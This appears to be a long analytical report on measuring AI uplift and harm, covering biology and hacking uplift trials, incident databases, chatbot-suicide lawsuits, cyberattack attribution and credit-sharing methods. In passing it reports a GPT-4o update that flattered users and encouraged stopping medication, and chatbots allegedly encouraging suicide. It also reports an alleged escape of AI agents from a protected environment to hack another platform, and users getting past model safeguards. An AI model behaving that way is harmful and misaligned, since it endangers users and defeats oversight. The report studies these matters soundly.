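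Most specialists had expected higher success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% of people would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner.

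### The same models, on a computer

A study with similar models found a large effect when novices worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes this work by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The researchers randomly assigned each of another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and some programming experience, to one of these conditions, usually for a single long task.

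AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four question sets that experts had answered. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better.

Both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results is unlikely to come from the models. The tasks explain more of the difference. An exam question written by an expert already contains the right technical terms, and a novice can paste it into a chatbot and copy out the answer. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and carry out the advice by hand. On the exam questions, the models often did better alone than novices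 did with AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Bean and colleagues found a similar gap when people asked chatbots about medical symptoms.

AI helped on every computer task except a long virology problem, where people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help there because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed AI to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result deserves little weight.

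A lack of hands-on skill does not fully explain the laboratory result, because the models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of Active Site's AI group. In the DNA task, 60 people had requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but many had requested several options at once. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could still have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

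That 41% probably overstates how the others would have done with better advice, since people who spotted the right pieces may already have been more capable. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience for protection at all, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

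### Why the evidence is old

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of this size with models from 2026. The closest update is a hacking trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of their 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. These models are now also out of date. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical training. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

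Developers have tested newer models with written tasks. Anthropic included two biological uplift trials in its April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the report, people who wrote virology protocols with that model made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for people who used the older Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. This comparison measures progress from one model to the next, and much work remains between a written protocol and a finished experiment.

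Laboratory trials are slow to organise. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to METR, which employs one of the trial's senior authors. Four frontier models came out while it was running, and the AI group received two new ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in the trial's last weeks. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

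METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. It estimates that LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million, more than the trial did. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing a second model with the same recruits adds little to the total cost.

The release schedule is harder to change. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), outside testers received the model on 26 October, and OpenAI released it on 17 November, 22 days later. An eight-week trial that began on the day they got access would have ended about five weeks after the release. However, SecureBio found no distinct jump in the model's biological abilities over earlier ones, and in such a case a recent trial of an older model might still be a fair guide. (A later section covers proposals for regular, publicly funded trials.)

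### From uplift to expected harm

Even a precise estimate of uplift is not an estimate of harm. In its simplest form, the step from one to the other is

extra attacks per year = uplift × people able and willing to try × chance that the remaining steps succeed

Suppose a trial finds that AI raises success in the laboratory by 10 percentage points. If 20 people a year would try, and 5% of those who succeed in the laboratory would complete the other steps an attack requires, AI adds 0.1 attacks a year, or one every ten years. With the same trial result, if only 2 people a year would try and 1% would complete the other steps, AI adds one attack every 500 years.

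*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) multiplies six factors to calculate the expected deaths per year from epidemics caused by lone attackers.

| Factor | Evidence available, in Righetti's judgement | Does a laboratory trial measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | High | No |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | Low | Partly, with an easier stand-in |
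| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles and avoid being caught | Medium | No |
| Share who would try in a given year | Low | No |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | Low | No |
| Deaths if it does | High | No |

Righetti then supposes that AI enables 10 more in every 100 science graduates to make an influenza virus and helps people draw up workable plans. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The 90% interval around the 14,000 estimate runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven outside reviewers gave a median of 8,000, also with a very wide interval. A bigger laboratory trial would not reduce most of that uncertainty.

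For the same step, Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely a large human-caused outbreak would be in 2028. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. This roughly doubles the risk, whereas Righetti's estimate rises sevenfold from a smaller gain in the laboratory. The difference may be partly because the forecasters' outbreaks include laboratory accidents, which AI help for novices would affect less. The stand-in tasks are also easier than making influenza, and Righetti's scenario adds help with planning.

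The trial's actual result changed forecasters' opinions only a little, which seems about right for a study with nine completions. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* applies the same approach to another kind of misuse, combining attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. The experts and forecasters surveyed expected total yearly damage from worms to rise two- to fivefold if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite-level exploits.

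### Novices or experts

A common objection is that these trials should study experts rather than novices. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model long before novices do. If regulators wait for a trial in which novices succeed, the warning may come years late. Past attackers have also had training. For example, the FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US army biodefence laboratory. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can let experts test far more designs, which could make the worst attacks both more likely and more harmful.

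But there are far more novices than experts. Righetti counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 20 million science graduates, or 133 graduates for each doctorate. Even if someone with a doctorate is ten times as likely to attempt an attack, as Righetti assumes, graduates would still make more attempts in total. AI also helps graduates more. In Righetti's scenario, it raises their chance of success in the laboratory from 1% to 11% and doubles the share who would try, so the risk from them rises 22-fold. For people with doctorates, the chance of success rises from 20% to 40%, and the risk only doubles.

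This reply depends on novices gaining about 10 percentage points, but in 2025 they showed no measurable gain even on easier tasks. Until a trial finds a gain that large, the objection is the stronger argument about present risk, and trials of novices are a poor choice as the only way to detect dangerous uplift.

Trials of experts are harder to run. METR points out that there are fewer experts to recruit and that success is difficult to define when the task is to invent something new. Experts also differ a lot from one another, but researchers could account for this by having each expert work both with and without AI, as METR did with programmers.

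### How far a trial resembles real misuse

The Active Site trial probably underestimated how useful AI could be. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, whereas a determined attacker might practise for months. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph, though a model can often judge from a picture whether an experiment is going wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People may also build better tools on top of a model after its release.

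Other features made the work easier than a real attack would be. The laboratory was fully equipped, the researchers had simplified some of the tasks, and nobody had to buy materials or hide from the police. Both groups had these advantages, which make their success rates too high as estimates for real attackers but could either widen or narrow the difference between the groups. If AI helps people find suppliers, for example, a trial that provides the materials doesn't measure that part of the uplift.

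The absence of safety classifiers helped only the AI group, so uplift from the public versions of the same models might have been smaller, though it is unclear by how much. In the hacking trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, but in Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the people with AI showed no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards.

METR believes nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what happens outside them. Inexperience with AI is the easiest of these explanations to test. A repeat of the trial could add a third group that gets the same models and several days of coaching on using them for laboratory work.

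## Incident reports and proof of cause in single cases

Some harms, such as a death after months of conversation with a chatbot, are too rare for any trial to detect. People learn of them from reports to journalists, regulators or courts. These reports can alert investigators to kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for. However, they cannot show how often such harm happens, and they rarely establish whether the person would have been safe without the AI system.

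### What the incident databases count

Two of the best-known collections of incident reports depend largely on news. The AI Incident Database is a public website where anyone can submit an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI-related headlines from around the world. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that a typical entry is a news event involving an AI system, not one person's experience of a particular product. For example, one entry concerns the New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, which was a decision by the police rather than a fault in the software. Adding up such entries gives little more than a rough count of news events of each kind.

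The databases are also a poor source on causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they contain only published or volunteered information, while developers hold the detailed records that investigators would need to trace a failure.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a database as a series of six filters. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database's staff or software then have to find the report and accept it as relevant. Losses compound across the filters. If a dramatic kind of harm passes each filter 90% of the time and a quieter kind passes each one half of the time, 53% of the dramatic cases reach the database but only 1.6% of the quieter ones do. If both kinds were equally common, the database would contain 34 dramatic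 cases for every quiet one.

Incident reports tend to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. Every case in the study reached the researchers through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, so none contains a child's own account.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues failures involving AI agents. One research website supplied more of its records than any other source, and a malware campaign counts as one record no matter how many victims it had. The paper therefore warns against using its counts to estimate how common failures are or how risky a vendor is.

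### Why a rising count need not mean rising risk

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose a database receives 100 reports about chatbots one year and 300 the next. Any of these explanations would fit:

| Change in use | Change in share reported | Change in harms per use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | none | none |
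| 2 times as much | doubled | down 25% |
| 4 times as much | halved | up 50% |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, predicts opposing effects on the share of incidents that get reported. Public interest in AI brings in more reports at the same time as use grows, but journalists cover fewer incidents once AI becomes routine. According to the paper, underreporting is probably by far the larger problem, though this seems hard to confirm from the reports alone.

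An incident rate needs a denominator, such as the number of users or conversations. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), OpenAI appears in more incidents than any company that files reports with the US securities regulator, except Google's owner, Alphabet. But more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, so incidents per user could still be low. The same study warns that news-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) argues that the most direct way to get denominators is through audit data from the organisations that deploy the systems. Records of near misses, which aviation has long collected in confidence, would also help.

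A rate also has to be compared with a baseline. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 81,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have discussed their distress with it, so finding such a conversation after a death does not show that the chatbot caused the death.

### A warning signal from drug safety

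Drug regulators have worked with this problem for decades, because nobody knows what share of side effects doctors and patients report. One of their methods compares reports with other reports instead of with users. An invented example applies it to chatbots:

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | c = 100 | d = 1,900 | 2,000 |

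The proportional reporting ratio is

(a ÷ (a + b)) ÷ (c ÷ (c + d)) = (40 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 2,000) = 20% ÷ 5% = 4

A common rule of thumb is to investigate when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and chance is an unlikely explanation, and Chatbot X easily meets all three conditions.

The ratio doesn't mean that X's users are four times as likely to have delusions. If X has 100 million users and the other chatbots have 50 million between them, X has 0.4 reports of delusions per million users and the others have 2. The ratio also depends on unrelated complaints. If a billing fault brought X another 600 reports, delusions would make up 40 of 800, or 5%, and the ratio would fall to 1, although nobody's health had changed. A newspaper article linking X to delusions could raise the ratio by prompting more people to report them.

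Even a real difference in rates could be a selection effect, if people already losing touch with reality prefer X. A high ratio is a reason to read the reports closely and ask the company for data on use, but it is not an estimate of the harm X causes.

### Pooling individual reports

To apply such methods to AI, researchers need reports from many people about the same product. Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which anyone affected by an AI system can report a bad experience. An administrator pools the reports and acts when a pattern emerges. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

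One of Dai and colleagues' examples is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and users complained on Twitter that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. The researchers suggest that likes and reposts pooled the complaints by showing that many people had the same problem. At about the same time, Reddit users were describing "spiritual delusions" after long use of ChatGPT, but OpenAI took no comparable public action. Dai and colleagues speculate that this was partly because Reddit presents separate personal stories. They also acknowledge the simpler explanation that OpenAI could not fix the delusions by reversing one update.

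In an earlier paper, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for such reports. It compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system. If people over 65 are 10% of users but submit 17.5% of reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. They may simply report problems more readily. If the number of reports per harm is at most 1.25 times the average in this group, then

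relative risk ≥ 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4

so these users suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

The administrator can repeat the test after every new report and for many groups at once. It then requires stronger evidence to limit false alarms, as safety committees do when they look at trial data several times.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the version and threshold used. Later studies confirmed that young men were most affected. The result is encouraging, but it makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. Public records also showed roughly who had received the vaccine, whereas only the provider knows who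 uses a chatbot.

The test assumes that older users report harms 1.25 times as readily as others, which the reports cannot confirm. If the true ratio were 1.75, the signal would disappear. The test also compares users only with each other, so it cannot rule out that older people suffer more harm than the average user but are still better off than they would have been without the system.

### From a group to one person

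A court has to decide what caused one person's injury. Under the "but-for" test, a defendant's conduct caused the injury if the injury would not have happened without it. This test applies the counterfactual from the first section to one individual. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%.

Studies of groups can supply a probability. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 chatbot users have a severe mental health crisis within a year, compared with 20 of 10,000 otherwise similar people who don't use it. The relative risk (RR) is 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5. The chatbot accounts for 10 extra crises among the 30, so

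probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR = 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3

If all 30 users sued and no other evidence distinguished them, each would have a one-in-three chance of being among the 10 whose crises the company caused. None would pass the "more likely than not" test, so the company would pay nothing. If the relative risk were above 2, the probability would exceed one-half and every claimant would win. At a relative risk of 3, for example, the probability would be two-thirds, and the winners would include the third of claimants who would have had a crisis anyway.

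The formula gives only a lower bound, because it counts the *net* increase. If the chatbot helped 10 people avoid a crisis and drove 20 others into one, there would still be 30 crises instead of 20, but the chatbot would have caused 20 of the 30, or two-thirds. If it had prevented all 20 crises that would have happened without it, it would have caused all 30 that did happen. One-third is exact only if the chatbot never prevents a crisis, and the data on the two groups can't establish that.

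A change in timing can also hide causation. If a chatbot causes a crisis in March that would otherwise have come in November, the year's total number of crises stays the same, even though the person would have been well in March without the chatbot. A court that rejects every claim with a relative risk below 2 therefore treats the lowest possible probability of causation as the most likely one.

The bound also assumes a fair comparison. If lonelier people choose the chatbot, the relative risk may be too high and the true probability may be below one-third. *Quantifying Automation Risk* gives a formula, the E-value, for how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the whole association:

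RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.5 + √0.75 ≈ 2.4

A recent break-up, for example, would have to be associated with a 2.4-fold increase in both chatbot use and crises, which is plausible. For a relative risk of 3, both increases would have to be 5.4-fold.

### Lawsuits over deaths after chatbot use

Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a type of injury, from specific causation, whether it injured a particular claimant. For chatbots and suicide, researchers lack a reliable relative risk even for the general question, because the trials of chatbots and loneliness were far too small to provide one. The lawsuits therefore depend heavily on each person's history and conversations with the chatbot.

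In an early case, Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a television character had encouraged him to take his life. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, writing that the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app. At that stage a court takes the claimant's allegations as true, so the judge did not decide what caused the death.

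One part of the ruling did depend on a counterfactual. Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known of the dangers, and the judge accepted this as enough for a claim of failure to warn. Goldman's critical commentary on the ruling, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, asks whether a parent who did not use the app would have seen a warning in it. The question is fair, because a warning that never reached her could not have led her to stop him. No jury considered it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and similar ones in Colorado, New York and Texas.

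The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach" and had systematically isolated him from the people he loved (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI answered that November that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It argued that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company also named misuse of ChatGPT as a possible cause (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*).

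Neither argument settles whether he would have died without the chatbot. The number of referrals is a process measure, and other messages in the same conversations could have outweighed the referrals. Earlier suicidal thoughts raise the probability that he would have died anyway, but they may also have made him more susceptible to what the chatbot wrote. Suppose that 20 in 10,000 equally vulnerable teenagers would die without a chatbot and 60 in 10,000 with one. The relative risk would be 3, and at least two-thirds of the deaths among users would be due to the chatbot, even though all of the teenagers were already at risk.

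The claimants also have to say what they are comparing ChatGPT with. In February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, ruling only that the cases were complex and suitable for handling together. The memorandum behind that request, included in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), attributes harm to particular design features, including a memory that stored intimate details and a tendency to affirm users' emotions. The natural comparison is therefore ChatGPT without those features, rather than no ChatGPT at all. A randomised trial of a safeguard could help make that comparison for users in general.

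Negligence in California requires that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. This test can resolve some cases that a purely counterfactual test can't, such as when two fires would each have burned down the same house on its own. In most cases, though, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so courts must still consider the counterfactual.

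Causation may be clearer in a newer case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Doctors know that stopping such medicine can cause seizures, so general causation is much easier to establish than it is for suicide. The court would still have to decide whether she would have reduced her dose anyway, perhaps with a schedule from a website.

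A company can win a lawsuit on grounds other than cause, even if its chatbot contributed to the harm. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Counting lawsuits measures harm no better than counting incidents does. Eight American states sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, mainly over unfounded safety claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more private suits that day, on top of a dozen earlier ones. None of these cases has yet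 produced a verdict on whether a chatbot caused a death.

### Cyberattacks that used AI and cyberattacks that needed it

Attributing cyberattacks to AI raises the same problem on a larger scale. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or at most about 7 a day.

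Organisations report these breaches to a regulator, so press attention probably distorts the count less than it distorts the AI Incident Database. A change in reporting alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold rise. But a break-in at one shared supplier could lead many organisations to file reports. The suspicion that AI played a part in many of the breaches is also weaker evidence than an investigation of each one.

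The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

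AI can make a difference even when an attack is not novel. It can reduce the effort an attack takes, which can lead criminals to attack organisations that were previously not worth it. Poor security and AI can also both be but-for causes of the same break-in, if the attackers would not have tried without AI and would have failed against updated software. The shares of attacks due to each cause can therefore add up to more than 100%.

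Invented figures for one country show how far apart the possible answers can be. The country had 200 attacks a month in spring and 800 in October. Attackers used AI in 700 of the October attacks. Without AI, they would still have carried out the other 100 in the same way, and 200 of the 700 with older tools.

| Measure | Attacks in October |
|---|---|
| Attacks that used AI | 700 |
| Increase since spring | 600 |
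| Attacks that would not have happened without AI | 500 |

Investigators can in principle get the first two figures by counting. The third requires estimating the 300 attacks that would have happened anyway. Researchers could look for a natural experiment, for example by checking whether attacks fall when a provider shuts down a reseller that supplied criminals with model access. But the criminals might switch to an open model within days, and the fall would then understate AI's total effect.

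The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 shows how hard it can be to prove AI's role in a single attack. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal said that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI.

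AI was part of this attack, but it is uncertain whether the theft depended on it. The hijacked tool may have been the only practical way in, or just the easiest. The hackers had prepared for months and would probably have looked for another route. The FBI had already blamed the same North Korean operation for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Without the tool, the hackers might have stolen the same amount, less or nothing, and attributing all $6.3 billion to AI assumes they would have stolen nothing.

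Cause is easier to prove when there is no human attacker. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for several campaign groups against five AI companies, alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform. If that account is right, the break-in would not have happened without the agents, because nobody else was trying to get in. The platform's owners would still have to establish how much the intrusion harmed them and their users.

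## From individual effects to a total for society

The studies so far estimate effects on particular users, patients, firms or workers. A claim about society has to cover everyone, and multiplying an average effect by the number of users is rarely enough. Researchers also have to count effects on other people, divide the credit when several systems or companies contributed, and put different benefits and harms on a common scale. For example, Tamkin and McCrory's sum of time savings across the American economy leaves out any harm that one person's use of AI does to others.

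### An advantage that disappears when everyone has it

Suppose 100 people apply for jobs and employers have time for 10 interviews. Researchers give a randomly chosen half of the applicants an AI tool that writes cover letters. Six of the 50 people with the tool get an interview (12%), as do four of the 50 without it (8%), a difference of 4 percentage points. Giving the tool to all 100 people would not produce four more interviews, because employers would still have time for only 10. Everyone's chance would go back to 10%, where it was before the tool existed. Half of the measured effect was a gain to people with the tool, and the other half was a loss to people without it.

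Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found signs of this pattern on Freelancer.com, a website where freelancers bid for short jobs. In April 2023, the site gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a tool that writes a cover letter for each job description. A difference-in-differences comparison of 2.4 million bids suggested that access to the tool raised the chance of hearing from an employer by about 5%, from a base of 7.4%, but small departures from parallel trends could explain that estimate. The share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project did not visibly change, although this was only a before–after comparison over a few months.

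The tool also made a tailored cover letter a weaker sign that the applicant had read the job description. After the launch, the link between tailoring and hearing from an employer weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool, probably because employers could not reliably tell which letters those were. Freelancers who wrote their own letters carefully therefore lost part of the benefit of doing so. The 5% estimate excludes any part of this loss shared by people with and without the tool.

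Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, estimated the loss from the weaker signal. They studied 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on the same site between January 2021 and July 2024, and used a language model to score how closely each application engaged with the job. Before ChatGPT, an application one standard deviation more tailored had the same advantage as a bid $26 lower, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By mid-2024, its advantage equaled that of a bid $15 lower. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating.

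Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market from the data from before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, partly because applicants had to compete more on price.

The simulation covers only one effect of AI and assumes its most extreme form. It leaves out any help that AI gives freelancers with the work itself, and real employers still paid some attention to tailoring in 2024. They also turned to other evidence, as Cui and colleagues found that an applicant's reputation score on the site became 22% more predictive of hearing from an employer. This helps established freelancers at the expense of newcomers, and it may not help employers much, since Galdin and Silbert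 estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that employers may have little choice. The more applicants differ in how easily they can produce good materials, the closer the socially best hiring rule comes to selecting the same people as credentials and work history alone would.

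Other studies show that the size and even the direction of the spillover can vary. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations, because the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters cared less about. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast interview, that AI can also make differences in skill easier to see under some conditions. This might happen if the most skilled applicants were also the best at using AI.

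To measure spillovers directly, researchers can randomise the share of applicants who get the tool in each of many separate job markets. For example, they might give it to nobody in some cities, half of the applicants in others and everyone in the rest. Comparing applicants with and without the tool in the cities where half have it gives the advantage of having it when others don't. Comparing the cities where everyone has it with those where nobody does gives the effect on the whole market. The trial needs many cities that don't share employers, and online job sites make such cities hard to find.

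### Dividing the credit

Even when researchers know the total effect, several AI systems may have contributed to it. Suppose two interchangeable chatbots each help people claim a state benefit that they would otherwise have missed. Either chatbot alone would help 100 people a year, and the two together also help 100. The leave-one-out effect of a chatbot is the total with both minus the total without that one:

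100 − 100 = 0

Each chatbot has an effect of zero by this measure, although 100 people are better off.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the whole 100 between them. To calculate it, researchers imagine adding the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one adds to the total.

| Order | Chatbot A adds | Chatbot B adds |
|---|---|---|
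| A, then B | 100 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 100 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 50 |

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, explains the four rules that only this formula satisfies. The shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and a contributor that never changes the result gets nothing. If the contributors work together on two projects, each contributor's share of the combined result is the sum of its shares in the two projects.

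Sempere prefers the Shapley value to the leave-one-out effect as a measure of impact. In one example, ten people each release a copy of the same harmful model, and one copy is enough to cause all the damage. The damage would have happened without any one of them, so each person's leave-one-out effect is zero. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the damage, which divides responsibility much more sensibly.

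But the Shapley value is a bad guide for deciding whether to withdraw one chatbot. A regulator who relied on it would expect 50 people to lose help, but none of them would lose it. It can also lead to wasteful spending. A third identical chatbot would have a Shapley value of 33 but help nobody new. A telephone line that helped 20 more people for the same money would be a better choice.

Leave-one-out effects can also mislead when several people are deciding at once. Sempere describes two donors who jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, although each could fund a separate project worth 10. If one donor left alone, the 15 units would be lost and only 10 gained, so both stay, even though they could achieve 20 by leaving together. A decision should depend on the difference between the options actually available, so the donors can avoid this mistake without Shapley values by comparing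 the two joint plans, worth 15 and 20.

The same calculation can cover a developer, a company that builds on the developer's model, and the users. In a hypothetical case, a company runs a health app on a developer's model, and 120 users a year take a wrong dose because of its advice. If the company had used older software, the number would have been 30. If the users had gone to the developer's own chatbot instead, it would have been 60, and if there had been no users, it would have been zero.

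| | Wrong doses avoided by removing this party | Shapley value | Shapley value if the users are taken as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 90 | 40 | 75 |
| Company | 60 | 25 | 45 |
| Users | 120 | 55 | – |
| Sum | 270 | 120 | 120 |

The developer's 40 is the average of what it adds in the six possible orders of arrival: 0, 0, 0, 60, 90 and 90. It adds nothing when it arrives before the users, 60 when only the users have arrived before it, and 90 when it arrives last.

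The leave-one-out effects now add up to more than twice the actual harm, because removing any one party would have prevented most of the wrong doses. The Shapley values add up to the actual harm, but the largest share goes to the people who were hurt. The harm couldn't have happened without them, but that doesn't mean they are to blame. Blame also depends on what each party knew and could have prevented, and courts have their own tests of cause.

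The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor, as the last column shows. Sempere gives a similar example, in which a charity's reminders lead to 500,000 more vaccinations in an Indian state. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that were all necessary. The calculation also needs a result for every combination of contributors, although usually only one combination has existed. In the health app's case, somebody would have to estimate both the 30 and the 60, because both are counterfactuals.

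### What people would accept to give up AI

Economists often convert benefits into money so that they can add up ones as different as a quicker report and a clearer explanation of a rash. Revenue is a poor measure of what chatbots are worth to their users, because most users pay nothing. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) explored another way to value digital services, by asking large numbers of people whether they would give up a service for a stated sum.

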